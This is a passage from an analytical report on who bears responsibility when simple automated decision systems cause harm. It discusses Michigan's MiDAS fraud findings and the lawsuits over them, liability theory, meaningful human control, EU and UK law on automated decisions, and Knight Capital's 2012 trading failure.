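| The deployer | The office telephones claimants | $60,000 |
| The designer | The designer adds the field | $20,000 |
| Each pays half | The designer adds the field, since $20,000 is less than its $50,000 share | $20,000 |

The deployer could do better by paying the designer to add the hospital field. Both would gain at any price between $20,000 and $60,000. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if such bargains cost nothing to make, the parties will reach the cheapest solution whichever of them is liable. But the deployer won't ask for the field if it doesn't know it's missing. The designer can make the bargain possible by explaining what the system leaves out.

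Sharing the loss can also fail to prevent it. If the hospital field cost $55,000, a party facing half of the $100,000 loss would save money by not adding it, and the office would save money by not making its $60,000 telephone calls. The loss would then occur even though $55,000 would have prevented it. A court can avoid this by making one party pay the whole loss, or by using a negligence rule, under which a party pays if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. The court has to consider the precautions together, because each looks worthwhile by itself, but the telephone calls prevent nothing once the program has a hospital field.

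In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell pointed out that liability rules also differ in how they affect the amount of an activity. Under negligence, a party that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to do less of the activity. Under *strict liability*, it pays for all the harm it causes, even without fault, so it has to consider whether each extra use is worth it. This difference matters for MiDAS because the agency also used it to search six years of past claims, some dating from 2007. Better letters would have made those searches less harmful, but many claimants had since moved house or thrown away their payslips, so it might have been wiser not to search at all.

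The easiest precaution in Michigan was probably for the agency to print a one-sentence warning on the questionnaire that it would treat a failure to respond as fraud. CSG had suggested a similar warning.

Cahoo may have been the cheapest cost avoider in her own case, since she could easily have opened her emails. But some people in any large group will miss a letter, and the agency could protect them all by changing its form once. Calabresi's principle also needs some limit based on fairness. Without one, it would let an office put the loss on a patient because there was a telephone beside her bed.

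### Who paid in Michigan

Liability encourages care only if the people who can prevent harm expect to pay for it. In the example, the designer spends $20,000 to avoid a $100,000 bill. If only 8% of the victims recovered their losses, the expected bill would fall to $8,000 and the designer would save money by leaving the field out.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit over its computer-made fraud findings. It agreed to suspend collections and review its decisions, and the agreement made permanent some changes it had already introduced, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also repaid money it had taken.

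Repayment did not cover lost homes or bankruptcies. A separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, and their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). They were about 8% of the 40,000 people wrongly accused, though many of the others had received refunds. The legislature set the money aside (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), so the officials who chose the rules probably bore little of the cost.

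*Cahoo v. SAS* was the main attempt to make contractors and individual officials pay. Cahoo's lawsuit began in 2017 and was named after a third contractor, which later left the case. FAST argued that the law under which she sued applied only to a "person", and that MiDAS was not one. Lawson rejected this, quoting the appeal court's 2019 ruling on an appeal by state officials, which said that "MiDAS did not create itself". FAST also said that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson replied that this defence protects people who rely on the law as it stands, whereas Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022), he confirmed that the claimants could sue the two remaining contractors as if they were part of the state, because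 their staff had worked so closely with the agency's.

Even so, the claimants won little. Lawson refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused, leaving four people with individual claims. In 2023 the appeal court gave Geskey and Moffett-Massey qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. The four had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case had held that such notices were inadequate. The judges agreed that it made no sense to let a program decide what claimants had intended, but said they would have ruled the same way if people had done all the work.

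The four then settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. FAST's side said the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible, while the claimants' lawyers said they were pleased. No court decided how much of the harm each company had caused.

The contractors' payment is less than 1% of the two settlements combined. It is that small because few claimants remained in the case, so it is not a reliable measure of the companies' share of responsibility. It also gives the next contractor little financial reason to be more careful.

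### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that liability leaves out something designers owe. Strict liability can determine who pays, but not what we should think of that person or how they should treat the victim. It also depends on local laws, which may be unjust.

Goetze starts from everyday cases in which people answer for something they did not do. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. The parents aren't to blame, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they merely told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they did not understand what being a parent involves.

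Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's behaviour *moral entanglement*. It arises when we can't clearly separate one person's agency from the behaviour of somebody or something else. The parents shaped the child, but the child acted independently. Entanglement gives the parents reasons to do some of what a guilty person would have to do, and these reasons are stronger when the connection is closer.

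Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems in two ways. Their choices continue to shape how the system responds to its inputs, and their profession puts them in a good position to foresee harm and correct it. When a system harms somebody, they should help to put things right and explain what happened, even if nobody can properly blame them. They may also take some credit when it does good.

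This fits a programmer at FAST fairly well. The programmer who turned the agency's rules into code may have had no say in them and may not have known how many letters would get lost. It would still be decent to explain the rules to the people they hurt and to help correct the rules. A statement that the claimants had conceded the company's innocence falls far short of that.

The account is less useful for dividing responsibility, for two reasons. First, Goetze measures the strength of a connection partly by how important it is to a person's identity, so a programmer who regards the work as just a job might owe less than a devoted one, which is hard to justify to a victim. Second, people who deploy a system are also entangled with it. The account therefore gives both designers and deployers something to do after harm occurs, but it doesn't determine which of them should have added the hospital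 field.

Goetze's idea is also less needed when a system follows fixed rules. The line between a programmer and a learning system may be blurred, but we can often find out who wrote a particular fixed rule and who approved it. If they should have seen the danger, they were at fault in the ordinary way. The idea is most useful when a designer was careful and the system still hurt someone.

### Meaningful human control

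Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing organisations for *meaningful human control*, an idea that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It has two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking means that a system and the people around it should respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing means that we should be able to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped design or use it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

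Pressing a button in each case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to have meaningful control. Agency staff sometimes made fraud findings themselves, but their involvement added little because they applied the same rules as MiDAS, so they too would find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered.

Tracing was also weak. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But in Mendyk's file, changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., were marked "batch", which indicates an automatic step. Years later, the agency could not say convincingly whether a person had made the decision, let alone whether that person had understood it.

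Tracking is harder to apply to a simple system, which can represent some of the facts that give people reasons but not the reasons themselves. A practical test, then, is to compare two cases that differ only in a fact that ought to matter and see whether the results differ. With MiDAS, we could compare a claimant who lied with one who made an honest mistake, or a claimant who ignored a letter with one who never received it. The two claimants in each pair often got the same result.

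We also have to decide whose reasons the system should track. MiDAS tracked the agency's wish to recover money quite well, but was much worse at tracking the legal requirement of intent and the claimants' interest in being heard. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still carry out bad policy, unless we include the interests of the people affected. We need an argument from outside the theory to decide which reasons count.

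The program can share the job of tracking relevant facts with a human examiner. If it flags a mismatch and an examiner with enough time asks about it, the two together can respond to facts that the program never receives. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) argues that a human supervisor also has to understand the system and be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations in each case.

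Another approach is to give the program only cases in which the facts it can't represent make no difference. An office could let it approve straightforward claims and send every possible refusal to a person. This can be enough if recorded facts determine which cases a person should see. Any simple system can follow the rule "Refer the case if there is no reply", but "Refer the case if there is a good excuse" requires the judgement that the system lacks.

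The office should limit what the program may do as well as which cases it handles, because a mistaken deduction can make a claimant lose her home, while a mistaken question wastes only a few minutes of her time. If MiDAS had been allowed only to send questions and draw up lists for examiners, it would have been just as bad at recognising fraud, but most of its errors would have wasted staff time instead of taking people's wages. Somebody would still have to review from time to time which cases the program should handle, since a change in the law or the population can turn a routine case into a difficult one.

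### Does the deployer own the deployment?

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that "the deployer owns the deployment" and that the model is only a component of it. The paper is about AI agents that can change files or run jobs on an organisation's computers, but its main point applies at least as well to a rule engine, which can't suffer professionally for its mistakes. The organisation bears the consequences, so it has to turn its liability into precautions before the system acts, because otherwise liability matters mainly after the damage is done.

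DeBardeleben would match those precautions to what a system can change and how easily people can undo the change. On that view, once MiDAS could seize tax refunds, the agency needed far stronger checks than it would have needed for a program that only listed mismatches. The agency is mainly responsible for the result because it decided to give MiDAS that power.

The slogan is less convincing if it means that designers have no responsibility after delivering the product. A deployer can manage only the risks it can discover. A small charity that buys a scoring tool may be unable to read its code or test it thoroughly, so it depends on the designer to say what the tool leaves out. Michigan's agency had much less excuse because it wrote the rules itself.

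Buddeberg argues for a wider kind of responsibility, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Young objected that if we think only of liability, people can escape responsibility by pleading ignorance, hiding behind an employer or pointing to their lack of power. She held that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, depending on their position and power. Even victims share it, since they know the injustice best and have the strongest motive to end it. Buddeberg adds that people must keep discussing the norms themselves and not treat existing regulations as final.

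The dispute between the agency and its contractors leaves out a wider responsibility. Michigan's legislators, officials and voters could all have asked whether a state in debt should rely on fraud penalties from unemployed people. But it would be harsh to tell Cahoo that she shared responsibility for reforming the agency, although she and others helped to expose it by suing.

Shared responsibility can also lead to inaction, as in the numerical example, where two parties who each bore half the loss did nothing. If everyone is responsible for improving a system, a manager can reasonably hope that someone else will start. Buddeberg's argument concerns what a society should discuss and change, but a designer and a deployer still need to know which of them has to test the form.

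### A table of duties

Each of the four principles suits a different question, and none is enough alone. Knowledge is a good guide to who should disclose or check something, and control is a good guide to who should stop a harmful system. Cost helps when either party could take the same precaution, and benefit helps to decide who should pay when nobody was careless. For simple systems, they suggest the following division.

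| Stage | The designer should | The deployer should | What moves the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a use | State what the system is for, which inputs it uses and which relevant facts it leaves out | Check that the system suits its purpose and the people it will affect | A deployer that goes beyond the stated purpose takes on the extra risk. A designer that encourages the new use takes it back. |
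| Setting the rules | Write them out in plain words and warn of results that look wrong | Confirm that they are lawful and justify them to the people affected | If the deployer supplies the rules, it answers for the policy, but the designer must still warn. A consultant who recommends a rule must help to justify it. |
| Testing before use | Try invented cases, including honest mistakes, missing records and no reply | Run the system on real past cases without acting on the results, and check a sample by hand | More testing falls to the designer if the deployer can't inspect the system, and to the deployer if the designer can't see real cases. |
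| Watching afterwards | Tell deployers about faults that appear elsewhere | Investigate random decisions, and count successful appeals and returned letters | A designer that maintains the system or sees its results must watch them too. |
| Stopping harm | Build a way to stop the system and reverse its decisions | Give a named person the power to use it, and make sure complaints reach them | Whoever learns of serious harm must tell the other, and whoever can stop it sooner must do so. |

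A contract can settle how the designer and deployer divide the costs, but it shouldn't remove either one's duty to a claimant, who never signed it and probably can't read it.

In Michigan, these duties would fall most heavily on the agency. It chose the rules, ignored advice about the form and let MiDAS take money before anyone had checked enough of its findings. FAST should have warned the agency that silence is poor evidence of intent to deceive. CSG warned the agency that the form was unclear, which made the agency mostly responsible for that problem. But CSG also recommended spreading people's earnings over weeks in which they might have earned nothing, and CSG is still responsible for that advice even though the agency chose to follow it.

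## What does the law now require of those who build and use simple systems?

The European Union's AI Act turns many of the duties in that table into law. It is strictest about "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets credit or public benefits. Designers will have to test and document systems for these uses and make sure people can oversee and stop them. Deployers will have to monitor the systems. But the Act covers only AI systems, and most simple systems probably fall outside its definition of AI.

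### Is a rule engine an AI system?

Under Article 3 of the Act, an AI system works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may keep learning after release, but does not have to. Recital 12, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

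The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use "infers how" to refer to the stage at which designers build the system. A spam filter counts as an AI system because it learned from labelled emails how to recognise spam, even if it never learns again. The definition excludes programs that follow fixed human instructions, without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. That seems to rule out the benefits program that sanctions everyone coded "missed appointment". It would probably also rule out MiDAS, Robodebt's averaging and the universal credit calculator if somebody ran them in the EU.

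Some rule-based systems do count, however. The Commission includes systems that reason from facts and rules supplied by experts, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would probably qualify. This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, because people wrote MYCIN's rules too. Perhaps the difference is that MYCIN combined many rules to reach a conclusion about a patient, while the benefits program looks up one code and acts on it. But business rule engines also combine rules, so the Act might cover a lender with 300 rules but not one with three. The guidelines don't give a dividing line, and they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ.

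Scores are just as hard to classify. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment took its points from past cases, which sounds like learning from data. But the guidelines exclude systems that perform no better than a "basic statistical learning rule", such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude some uses of logistic regression, an old method of fitting a formula to past cases. Lenders have long used this method to score borrowers, and credit assessment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, according to National Law Review. It would be odd for lawmakers to list credit assessment but leave out one of its most common tools. The guidelines are not binding, so the final decision would rest with the EU's Court of Justice.

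There is a reasonable case for leaving fixed rules out of the Act. Its high-risk duties address problems such as unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and people can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do. But the duties also address poor accuracy, and MiDAS was usually wrong when it found fraud by itself. The people it accused had no more chance to read its rules than if it had been a neural network, and tests on past cases and a person with the power to stop it would have helped them just as much.

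A wider definition would not have put every spreadsheet under heavy regulation, because for most AI systems the Act imposes duties only when the use is risky. It is therefore hard to see why the way a system is built should matter so much when it is used for decisions about credit or benefits.

### What changed in 2026

Designers and deployers of systems that do count as AI now have more time to comply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, did not change the definition of an AI system. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit and benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. It also softened a duty that already applied. Designers and deployers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee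 any particular level.

Systems already in use before the new dates come under the high-risk duties only if their design is later changed significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore keep an old expert system indefinitely without taking on these duties, as long as it made no significant design changes, which gives it a reason to put off improvements. Adding one field would probably not count as a significant change, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

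### When a score is a decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to the simplest systems as well as the most advanced. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
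- a law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who makes such a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

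The Court held that calculating the score could itself be a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have withheld an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the party with the information, in line with the principle of knowledge. The bank may still have duties of its own, because its refusal may also be an automated decision.

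SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers behave. It could tell banks to treat the score as one factor among many, but it might not know whether they did. The Court also did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision, so it is unclear whether SCHUFA's scores would count as decisions if a bank overruled one in five.

Under Article 22, a law could authorise the benefits program, but it would have to let the hospital patient put her case to a person and challenge the result. An office might try to avoid this requirement by having a clerk approve every sanction. She could then use the Court's reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the program had already decided, because the clerk nearly always agreed with it. That case involved two separate organisations, so it doesn't settle whether the argument would work when the clerk and the program belong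 to the same office.

Adding a hospital field would trigger a stricter rule, because a hospital stay is health data. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. The office could avoid this restriction with an "other reason" box that sends the file to a member of staff to decide, since the program would no longer make the decision.

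For now, the existing Article 22 applies, but the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

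Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most important decisions about people without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, so having a clerk approve every sanction unread should not exempt an organisation from the safeguards.

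### Software as a defective product

People injured by software may soon find it easier to get compensation from its maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It covers products first sold or used commercially after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought that date forward by one day.

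Software counts as a product whether or not it learns. It is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is an objective standard like those courts use in negligence. A new machine that gave radiation overdoses, as the Therac-25 did, would clearly be defective. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't escape by showing that somebody else also contributed to the harm, or by relying on a contract that limits what it owes the victim. A designer who lost a case might still recover part of the money from others who were liable.

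The directive would also help people who, like the sub-postmasters, can't see the records that might show a fault. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This is the opposite of the English presumption that computers work, but the directive applies only to claims for compensation and does not bind Britain.

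Its greatest weakness for victims of simple decision systems is that it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover losing a benefit or being refused a loan. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so somebody who became ill after receiving a false debt notice might have a claim. She would still have to persuade a court that software can be *unsafe* because it sends people wrong bills.

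Most of the directive's duties fall on manufacturers. These include companies that build software for their own use and companies that substantially modify a product and put it back into use. A deployer that only buys a scoring tool is generally not a manufacturer, even if it uses the tool badly.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading programs have their own rules, and the best-known case under them concerns Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

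Knight's router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled them. One of its old features, called Power Peg, worked roughly like this:

```
send a small order to the market
add the shares traded to a running count
repeat until the count reaches the size of the customer's order
```

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the running count to an earlier part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

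In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code used the same yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete. A technician installed the update in stages but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

From 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders even though another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled.

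Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But nothing connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen was lagging and did not display limits. The router kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

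The technician could easily have taken the blame for a failure of the wider system, but the SEC charged the firm. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013).

### Limits instead of judgement

This was the SEC's first case under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would take the firm past its financial limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

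The router did not need judgement to meet this standard. A second simple program could have supervised it:

```
if   the router has traded more shares than customers ordered
or   the firm's total position is above its limit
then stop sending orders
```

The market access rule sets a standard for orders and a duty for the broker, which in Sellars's terms are an ought-to-be and an ought-to-do. The broker still needs judgement to choose the controls. When Knight first reviewed its controls under the rule, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data left over from a weekend exercise. It corrected that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop mistaken orders.

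The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, under the MiFID II directive, are more detailed. Firms must test their programs and limit the price and size of orders. They must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat before the program shuts off and a person has to switch it back on, a safeguard that Power Peg needed. And they must have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

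Controls like these are better at catching a program that departs from its owner's plan than at catching a bad plan. The investor whose sale set off the 2010 flash crash wanted to sell, so comparing the sales with the order would have shown nothing wrong. A pause when the price fell sharply might have helped, but someone would first have had to decide that the price mattered. A price limit would have blocked B2C2's sales of ether, though these American and European rules don't cover ordinary cryptocurrency trades.

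A benefits office can't simply copy the trading rules. A broker can usually switch off a faulty program and lose only some business, but an office that switches off its payment program may leave all its claimants without money. A kill switch for a benefits office would instead stop sanctions and leave payments running.

### Which harms fall between these laws?

| Law | When it applies | Who has the main duties | What can follow |
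|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system infers how to produce its outputs, and its use is high-risk (duties start in December 2027 or later) | Designer and deployer | Regulators can order changes and impose fines |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision seriously affects a person | Whoever makes the decision, which can include the maker of a score | Human review, an explanation, a chance to contest the decision, fines and sometimes compensation |
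| UK data law | An important decision involves no meaningful human participation | The organisation that makes the decision | Similar rights, but with fewer limits on automating in the first place |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes injury, damages property or destroys data | Manufacturer | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| SEC market access rule | A broker has direct access to the market | Broker | Penalties and orders to improve controls |
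| EU algorithmic trading rules | A program sets the terms of orders, such as timing, price or size | Investment firm | Action by regulators |

Suppose a European agency ran a copy of MiDAS and had a clerk approve each finding after a quick look. The AI Act would probably not apply, because people wrote all the rules. The Product Liability Directive would not cover a claimant who had lost only money. Article 22 of the GDPR might help, but she would first have to show that the clerk's approval made no real difference. If she failed, she would have to rely on ordinary appeals. Many of the people MiDAS accused missed their chance to appeal because they never saw the letter.

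Businesses have even less protection. Article 22 and the Product Liability Directive protect individuals, so a small company that can't borrow because of a wrong score can't use either. The market rules also leave some losses uncompensated. The SEC found that Knight's trades had given some other traders worse prices, but the measures it announced, a penalty and a consultant, did not repay them.

The most serious gap concerns bad rules that a program applies correctly. An official reviewing Danielle Johnson's universal credit would have had to apply the same regulation and would have reached the same figure. She won her case because public authorities have to act rationally, which private lenders and insurers generally don't have to do. Their customers have no general right to sensible rules, though they can challenge a senseless one under contract, consumer or discrimination law.
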